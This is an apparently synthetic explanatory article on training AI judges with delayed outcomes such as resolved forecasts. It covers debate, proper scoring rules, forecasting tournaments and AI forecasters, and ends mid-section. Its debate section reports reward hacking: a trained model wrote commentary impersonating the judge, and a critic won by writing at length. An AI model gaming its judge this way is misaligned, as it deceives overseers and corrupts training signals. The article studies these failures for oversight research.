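# Delayed real-world outcomes as ground truth for training AI judges

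## What it means to train a judge on outcomes that arrive later

An AI judge is a model that produces evaluations, such as a probability that a claim is true, a score for a research plan, or a verdict on which of two arguments is better. Developers use AI judges to grade the work of other models because having people read all of it would be too slow and expensive. The grades often serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many responses and shifts towards those that received higher grades. A model trained this way can pick up its judge's faults, so it matters a good deal what the judge learns from.

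Trainers can teach an AI judge using delayed outcomes, which are facts that settle whether a judgement was right but become known only afterwards. Examples include whether a forecast comes true, what a second laboratory finds when it repeats an experiment, and what effects a decision has. Trainers can treat these outcomes as ground truth, the answer against which they measure and correct the judge. The outcomes do not depend on the opinions of the judge or the people who built it. However, they can take days or decades to arrive, and many of the things a judge evaluates never produce one.

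### The debate game and its judge

The judge is especially important in a game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each model to win as often as it can.

The paper's example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A person who could not have listed every consideration can still settle that last point. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

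Some evidence suggests that debate helps judges reach the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued over short stories that the judge could not read. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, but they expected human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts. In more recent work, a language model often judges from the start. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to play two roles on mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique of it. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is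 correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The reward depends only on these votes and on penalties for bad formatting and excess length, so anything that changes the votes affects the training, even if it is irrelevant to the mathematics.

The judge in that experiment was frozen, meaning the researchers fixed it before training began and never updated it. A co-trained judge is updated while the models it evaluates train against its verdicts. Michael and colleagues recommended something like this for future debate training. Debaters have the entire training run to find a frozen judge's weak points. Updates can fix those weak points, but only if the trainers have labels that reveal them.

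### Why a judge can keep its errors

Kenton and colleagues could watch Alice find the weak points because mathematics problems come with an answer key, which they withheld from the debate training and used to measure accuracy. In a comparison run without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of her answers fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal. Alice's solutions came to include commentary that impersonated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

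Eight votes per solution did not prevent this, because voting reduces random error but not systematic error. If a judge errs at random on 30% of its votes, a majority of nine independent votes is wrong only about 10% of the time, and more votes reduce the figure further. But if the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, all nine votes will be wrong. Language-model judges have several known biases of this kind. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that their judges' verdicts depended on the order of the debaters and the length of the arguments, so they ran every judgement twice with the order swapped and capped the word count.

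Adding a critic, Bob, to the game raised peak accuracy on held-out problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, and accuracy held up as training continued. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length, which also exploited a systematic error.

Training a judge on its own earlier verdicts cannot correct its systematic errors, because the training targets contain the same errors. Labels from people who read the same transcript can correct mistakes those people notice, but if the transcript misleads them too, their labels repeat the mistake. Irving and colleagues made the general point that when a model learns from human answers, more data can remove unsystematic errors but cannot otherwise take the model beyond its training data. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026)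 cites evidence that even trained human judges show hindsight bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure or claim they meet), and notes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

Training against the judge makes matters worse. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that trained debaters may end up consulting humans on questions very different from the ones humans ordinarily answer. People might be wrong on 1% of everyday questions but on most of the questions skilled debaters steer them to. One reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the human error rate when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare with. This is a good objection, but it can be at least partly answered for questions that resolve later, because their outcomes provide the ground truth.

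In a debate over whether a new drug will succeed in its trial, one debater might give a long, fluent but mistaken account of the drug's mechanism that persuades the judge and three human readers. Nothing in the transcript will correct them, even if the developers hire more readers, but the trial result will, because it contains information that nobody had during the debate. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a model judge, which re-evaluates the information already available to the predictor, and the resolution of an event, which provides new evidence.

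There is also some reason to think that judges lack labels rather than ability. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the answer key, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect. That key is available immediately in mathematics, but elsewhere trainers have to wait for it.

### Where later outcomes come from

The simplest source of delayed outcomes is a resolved forecast. For example, a judge gives a probability that a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting. After the bank announces its decision, someone resolves the question by declaring the outcome under a procedure agreed in advance. The delay is commonly days to months, and for the training questions used by Turtel and colleagues it was days to several weeks.

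Experimental results generally take longer. For example, a judge might read a published psychology study and estimate the chance that a second team will find the same effect when it repeats the study with new participants. Recruiting the participants and analysing the data usually takes months and can take more than a year. Some computer experiments, however, finish overnight.

The remaining source is the consequences of decisions. For example, a court releases a defendant before trial, and months later the defendant either appears in court as required or does not. Such outcomes exist only because someone made a decision, and a different decision would have produced a different record.

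### Scoring a probability against what happened

An outcome becomes a training signal through a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed result into a number. Let *p* be the probability the judge gave, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two most common rules, in the form where lower is better, are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

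The first goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a note by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they thought. (His version added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2; the version above runs from 0 to 1.)

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.8. A judge that reports 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A judge that reports 1.0 scores 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an expected score of 0.20. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 either way. In general, if the judge reports *p* and the true chance is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The judge controls only the first term, which is zero only when *p* = *q*,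 so it gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score only by honestly reporting the true chance.

Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Counting right and wrong verdicts is not strictly proper. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, the count depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half, so a judge whose actual estimate is 0.8 scores the same if it reports 0.51 or 0.99.

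The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the true chance is 0.8, the expected log score is about 0.50 for a report of 0.8, 0.93 for a report of 0.99, and infinite for a report of 1.0. Turtel and colleagues use the negative of this score as a reward, and keep the probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 so that the reward stays finite.

A judge that predicts the true probability gets the best Brier score on average, but not on every question. On a single question with a true chance of 0.8, a judge that predicts 1.0 has a four in five chance of scoring better than one that predicts 0.8. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the judge that predicts 0.8 has the better average score about 95% of the time.

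A judge's average Brier score mixes different qualities, and a standard piece of algebra separates them; *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Group the judgements by the probability stated. In group *k*, let pₖ be that probability, qₖ the share of claims that turned out true, and wₖ the group's share of all judgements. The group's average score is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ), the same expression as before. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all claims that turned out true. The weighted average of qₖ(1 − qₖ) equals b(1 − b) minus the spread of the qₖ around *b*, which gives:

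Average Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term measures calibration, and it is zero when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims given 70% come true 70% of the time. The second measures discrimination, which is how well the judge separates claims that turn out true from those that turn out false. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and peaks at 0.25 when half of the claims are true. The first two terms are called "reliability" and "resolution" in older papers.

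*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) has an example that shows why the split is useful. Six equally common kinds of event have true chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. A forecaster states the first five exactly but says 100% for the sixth. Uncertainty is 0.21, discrimination about 0.029 and calibration error about 0.034, so the Brier score is roughly 0.215. That is worse than the 0.21 the forecaster would have scored by giving the base rate of 30% every time. Changing the 100% to 55% lowers the score to 0.181. Trainers can often fix calibration like this by relabelling a judge's probabilities once enough outcomes are in, but fixing poor discrimination requires a judge that extracts more information from the case.

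Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of questions, since a low score may just reflect easy questions. Forecasters with equal scores may also differ in usefulness. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes two perfectly calibrated forecasters with identical discrimination. One gives only probabilities of 0%, 50% or 100%, and the other gives only about 21% or 79%. The first is more useful to someone who acts on any probability above 25%, and the second to someone who acts only above 50%.

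### Delay, noise, missing labels and drift

All of this arithmetic takes for granted that an outcome is at hand for each judgement. In practice four things get in the way.

Label delay is the time between a judgement and the outcome used to score it. Until the outcome arrives, trainers have no reward to give. They then have a single number and must work out which judgement, or which step in the reasoning behind it, should receive that reward. This is called the credit assignment problem.

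Noise is the part of an outcome that is unrelated to the quality of the judgement. An event with a well-founded 80% forecast still fails to happen one time in five, and the person or program that declares the result sometimes gets it wrong. This noise averages out over many questions, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

A label is missing when the trainers do not have the outcome. Some missing labels are censored, meaning the outcome is not yet known at training time. Counting these as failures would teach the judge that slow events do not happen. Others are selective, meaning the outcome is observed only for cases that received a particular decision, such as defendants whom a court released.

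Drift is change during the delay that makes an old label less informative about present judgements. The world, the mix of cases, or the model itself may have changed. A judge of debates is especially vulnerable to drift because the debaters keep training while the outcome is pending. By the time it arrives, they may no longer make the kind of argument it would have corrected.

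## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Researchers have scored human political forecasters against later events on a large scale. The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first big study in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recount in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. However, Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get their cooperation, and there was no contest to win. The study therefore measured how well experts usually forecast, not how well people could forecast if they tried hard and knew they were being scored.

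### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams gave daily probabilities on questions of the kind intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Each team could choose how to recruit and train its forecasters and how to combine their predictions.

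IARPA ranked the teams by their Brier scores, averaged across days as well as questions, which rewards being right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 60% for the first ten days and 90% afterwards averages 0.025, while one who makes the same change on day 50 averages 0.085.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock launched with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Of its best combined daily forecasts, 86.2% were on the right side of 50%. These forecasts beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%. Tetlock and colleagues attributed gains of roughly 10% each to better recruits, training, and teams or markets, though they measured these gains against different baselines.

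Extremizing, a better way of combining forecasts, improved on simple averaging by another 35%. It moves the crowd's probability away from 50%. If many people each say 70% based on partly different evidence, someone with all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 70% into about 84%.

### What feedback taught and what selection achieved

The project also ran experiments on its forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. The researchers randomly assigned people to take a 45-minute course or not, and to work alone or in a team. The most effective course taught forecasters to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first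 year, the researchers named the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams.

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, by the stage of the question at which people made the forecast. The researchers used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so the table halves their scores. (This is exact only for questions with two possible outcomes, which most had.)

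| Group in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with course | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no course | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, with course | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters are far ahead at every stage. They did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if luck had decided the first-year ranking. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) describes the same result two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants, documents that skill was also fairly stable among forecasters in general. A ranking based on resolved questions can therefore identify people who will keep forecasting well.

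Besides selecting the superforecasters, the researchers gave them a flattering title and talented teammates. The superforecasters responded by working very hard, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating cannot fully explain their lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week of a question. But the researchers did not keep a comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams, so nobody can say how much of the lead came from talent and how much from the new surroundings. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

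It is harder to tell what people learned from feedback. All forecasters could see their own Brier scores, so there is no comparison group without feedback. The course improved accuracy, but it taught general rules, and people who took it were already ahead near the start of the first year, when few outcomes were known. People who returned after a season of scored questions did not do significantly better than newcomers in the same condition.

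Some indirect evidence suggests that feedback improves calibration. Mellers and colleagues found their forecasters well calibrated overall, and note that the same is true of weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who also get regular, unambiguous results. Tetlock's earlier experts were overconfident. These groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The tournament is better evidence for using outcomes to choose between AI judges than for using them to train one. Training could still work, because an algorithm can adjust a model after thousands of questions, while a human forecaster gets a few dozen scores a year and has to guess what to change.

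### How a market pays its traders

Several hundred of the project's forecasters traded in prediction markets each year. In the usual design, a continuous double auction, traders post offers to buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to make ten cents by buying at 60 cents. Purchases like this push the price up, so the price can serve as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

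An auction needs a buyer and a seller for every trade, and on obscure questions there may be neither. The economist Robin Hanson designed market scoring rules to get around this. The operator posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the question resolves, the operator pays each trader according to how much they improved the score. With the Brier score, a trader who moves the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives:

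Payment = (p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²

For example, the operator opens the market at 50%, Ana moves the probability to 70%, and Ben moves it back to 60%. If the event happens, Ana gains 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 and Ben loses 0.07. If it does not, Ana loses 0.24 and Ben gains 0.13. If the true chance is 60%, Ben's expected payment is 0.01, and Ana's is zero because she moved the probability from ten points too low to ten points too high.

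Traders cannot change the score of the probability already posted, so they maximize their expected payment on a single trade by entering their honest estimate. In total, the operator pays the opening score minus the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the opening probability is 50%, this is at most 0.25, or about 0.69 with the log score used in Hanson's best-known version.

Market scoring rules solve one kind of credit assignment problem by paying people for what they add, so someone who repeats the current price earns nothing. But the payment also depends on the order of trading. If two people know the same fact, the first to use it gets all the money.

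*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares auction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and receive Brier scores. The experiment randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one method or the other and covered 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the beginning of long questions. Using both methods may be best. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining stated probabilities with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

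Polls are also more convenient for training because they provide a probability and a score for every judge on every question. But their best results depend on judges' track records, which don't exist until enough earlier questions have resolved.

### How many resolved questions a verdict needs

Ben's 0.01 is also the average penalty a judge receives for saying 70% when the true chance is 60%. This is tiny compared with the effect of luck on the score for any one question.

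Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had bad luck on one question. In September 2011 they began estimating the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, roughly the rate of such events in past four-month periods, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 or so of untrained people working alone.

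To see how many questions it takes for skill to show through, compare a judge that says 60% with one that says 70% on questions where the true chance is 60%. When the event happens, the second judge's score is better by 0.07. When it does not, the second judge's score is worse by 0.13. So its average loss per question is:

0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01

The two results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098. Over *n* independent questions, the average loss has a standard error of 0.098/√*n*. A common rule is to trust a gap once it reaches two standard errors. A gap of 0.01 reaches that threshold when 2 × 0.098/√*n* = 0.01, which takes about 384 questions.

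With 384 questions, the expected gap between the two judges equals the threshold, so the observed gap will fall short about half of the time. For an 80% chance of passing it, the comparison needs about 775 questions. With 100 questions, the worse judge will be ahead about 13% of the time.

More generally, if one judge gives the true chance *q* and the other is off by *d*, the number of questions needed for a gap of two standard errors is:

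n = 16 · q(1 − q) / d²

Detecting an error of 20 percentage points takes 96 questions, and detecting an error of five points takes 1,536. Bad judges can therefore be identified quickly from outcomes, but choosing between two good judges this way takes much longer.

These figures all assume that questions are independent, but real questions are often related. Ten questions about the same war may all depend on one ceasefire. If questions come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 384 questions are equivalent to about 104 independent ones, and the evaluator needs about 1,420 questions to match 384 independent ones.

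Questions provide less independent evidence when something like a financial crisis affects all of them. If every pair of questions has a correlation of just 0.05, no number of them can provide more information than 20 independent questions. Spreading questions across subjects and years reduces this problem, but collecting more forecasts on the same events does not help much. The 743 people in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* made more than 150,000 forecasts about only 199 events.

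### Writing questions and declaring outcomes

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets work only if people can agree on what happened. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. They also describe two common excuses for failed predictions: that the event almost happened, and that it will happen eventually. A numerical probability and a deadline prevent these problems. One tournament question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012, and specified that resigning, losing a vote and leaving in any other way all counted.

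Even careful wording can leave gaps. The question about the South and East China Seas required at least one civilian death, and the man who died was a coast guard officer. It is best to decide whether coast guard officers count as civilians before anyone makes a forecast.

Longer-range questions are often worse as ground truth. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and it answered 7%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one interpreted the question. The AI system also mentioned that the country does not routinely count colds, so there might be no agreed outcome even in 2040.

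Mistaken resolutions are especially harmful to confident forecasts. Suppose events in some group happen 95% of the time, and the person declaring outcomes gets 5% of them wrong at random. The recorded frequency will be 90.5%, and a judge trained on these records will learn to predict that figure, even with more data.

Organizers can annul questions that turn out to be unclear. Metaculus, a forecasting website, left annulled questions out of its spring 2026 comparison of humans and AI systems. Excluding them keeps bad labels out of the scores, but the scores then provide little evidence about performance on messy questions, where good judgement may be most useful.

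Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) warns that Metaculus's recorded resolution date can be later than the event itself. Trainers who treat that date as the moment the answer became known may give a model news articles that already contain the answer. This is an example of leakage, where information from after the prediction date reaches the model.

### The bias towards questions that resolve soon

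Organizers cannot score a forecast until its question resolves, so they prefer questions that resolve soon. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains that IARPA's questions typically resolved within 12 months so that the agency could check the forecasts. In the project's first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The events in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament all resolved between January and May.

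A good record on questions that resolve within a few months is only weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade. Over a few months, the safest guess is usually that things will stay as they are. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A judge that learns this habit from short-term questions may apply it to long-term ones, where it is much less reliable. Forecasts for the next decade need other methods, such as markets that settle without waiting for the outcome.

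Collecting outcomes before the deadlines have passed causes another bias, because some labels are censored, meaning not yet known. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether something will happen within a year, and 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, ten questions have resolved "yes" and none has resolved "no", because a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. A judge trained only on the resolved questions would learn that these events always happen. If the trainers counted the other 90 as "no", it would learn that the events happen 10% of the time. To get the correct 20%, the trainers have to wait the full year or correct statistically for the questions still open.

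### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

On short-range questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. One source of evidence is FutureEval, a tournament series in which Metaculus compares AI systems (bots) with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots cannot see. Metaculus selects the ten bots that do best on one set of questions and scores them as a team on another, so luck on the first set does not raise the team's score.

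In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the bot team by 20.03 points per question. By spring 2026, their lead was 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result, with the professionals leading by 0.26 points (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could easily be six points in either direction. With the same noise per question, showing that a 0.26-point lead was not due to chance would take about 600 times as many questions.

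Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In spring, professionals had taken nine of the top ten places by average score. Combining more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

AI systems have also done well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August 2026, including first. He works with one of the companies that build these systems.

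The other main source is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 announcement from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. In early results for the data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

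The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and as of July it planned a new human round for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. The human sample is also small, since only 57 of the 90 platform questions that the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026.

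Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters, including the human ones, the market price on platform questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares the scores of 527 sets of forecasts with what each would have scored by copying that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

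The market price accounts for much of a model's score on these questions. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Trainers who reward a judge for its raw score on such questions may therefore end up with a judge that copies the market price. They can instead reward the judge only for improving on the price it saw, as a market scoring rule does.

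## Forecasts that take years or decades to resolve

If developers ask an AI judge to forecast an event in 2050, newer models will have replaced that judge long before the outcome is known. Developers could still use the outcome to train a successor or to find out which forecasting methods worked, provided they kept the question, the evidence available at the time and the judge's probability. But by 2050, lessons from the 2020s may be out of date.

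Old forecasts might shorten the wait, because some predictions from past decades have now reached their target dates. But few are usable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many historical long-range forecasts are too vague to score. Others depend on figures that nobody reliably measures any more.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* project produced a small set of forecasts that are precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, he asked some participants about events up to 25 years away, and the last of these questions could not be resolved until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

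Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan and Iran, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers chose these topics because change is slow but does happen. They avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be US president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

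The table gives average Brier scores. "Experts" are people who had worked or published on the topic in question.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Always say 0% | Always say that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
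| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On 25-year forecasts, experts and non-experts both beat the two simple rules, even though the second rule uses a frequency that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Experts forecast better than non-experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On the 25-year nuclear questions, experts assigned an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the experts' lead came from being better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

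The evidence is weaker than it looks because only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and two of them appear in both years' questions. The significance tests also treat 42 nuclear questions at three horizons as 126 separate observations, although a bomb test in the first five years counts at all three horizons. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, that the procedure was rushed, and that they picked questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right.

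The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts put it at 11% within 25 years and non-experts at 18%, so the experts scored better when nobody did. Their estimates for the next 100 years were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so the experts' better score doesn't help in choosing between forecasts for 2097. A single nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, so one outcome can't show whether the experts judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

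### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The organizers asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others about 2100. They rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. They wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short run tended to hold particular long-run views.

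*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved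 accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks for language models, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. On climate technology, superforecasters were closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

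Participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that forecasting skill does not carry over to long horizons. With 38 questions, many of them related, and participants of similar ability, luck can hide real differences in skill. Noise in the accuracy scores also pulls any correlation towards zero. Still, the result means that trainers cannot currently use the short-run scores to decide whose view of 2100 an AI judge should learn.

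### When the world changes faster than forecasters expect

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table gives examples, including two of Todd's own forecasts on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

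| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
| AI company leaders | Developments expected in six months | Roughly 6 to 18 months |
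| Todd | FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd | FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most forecasters did, and his forecast was still off by years. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%.

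Other comparisons are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that covered the benchmarks FrontierMath and Cybench. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but its forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at 65% of the predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later at about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

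Todd's groups mostly answered different questions, so his ranking is informal. A single acceleration in AI also drove many of the results, so they are less independent than they look. They are still a good example of drift. A judge trained on the tournament's 38 outcomes, where the no-change rule did well, would have learned to favour the status quo and then done badly on AI, even though its training labels were correct.

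### Paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters

Trainers who cannot wait for an outcome can instead grade the judge's written reasoning against a rubric or compare its probability estimate with other forecasts.

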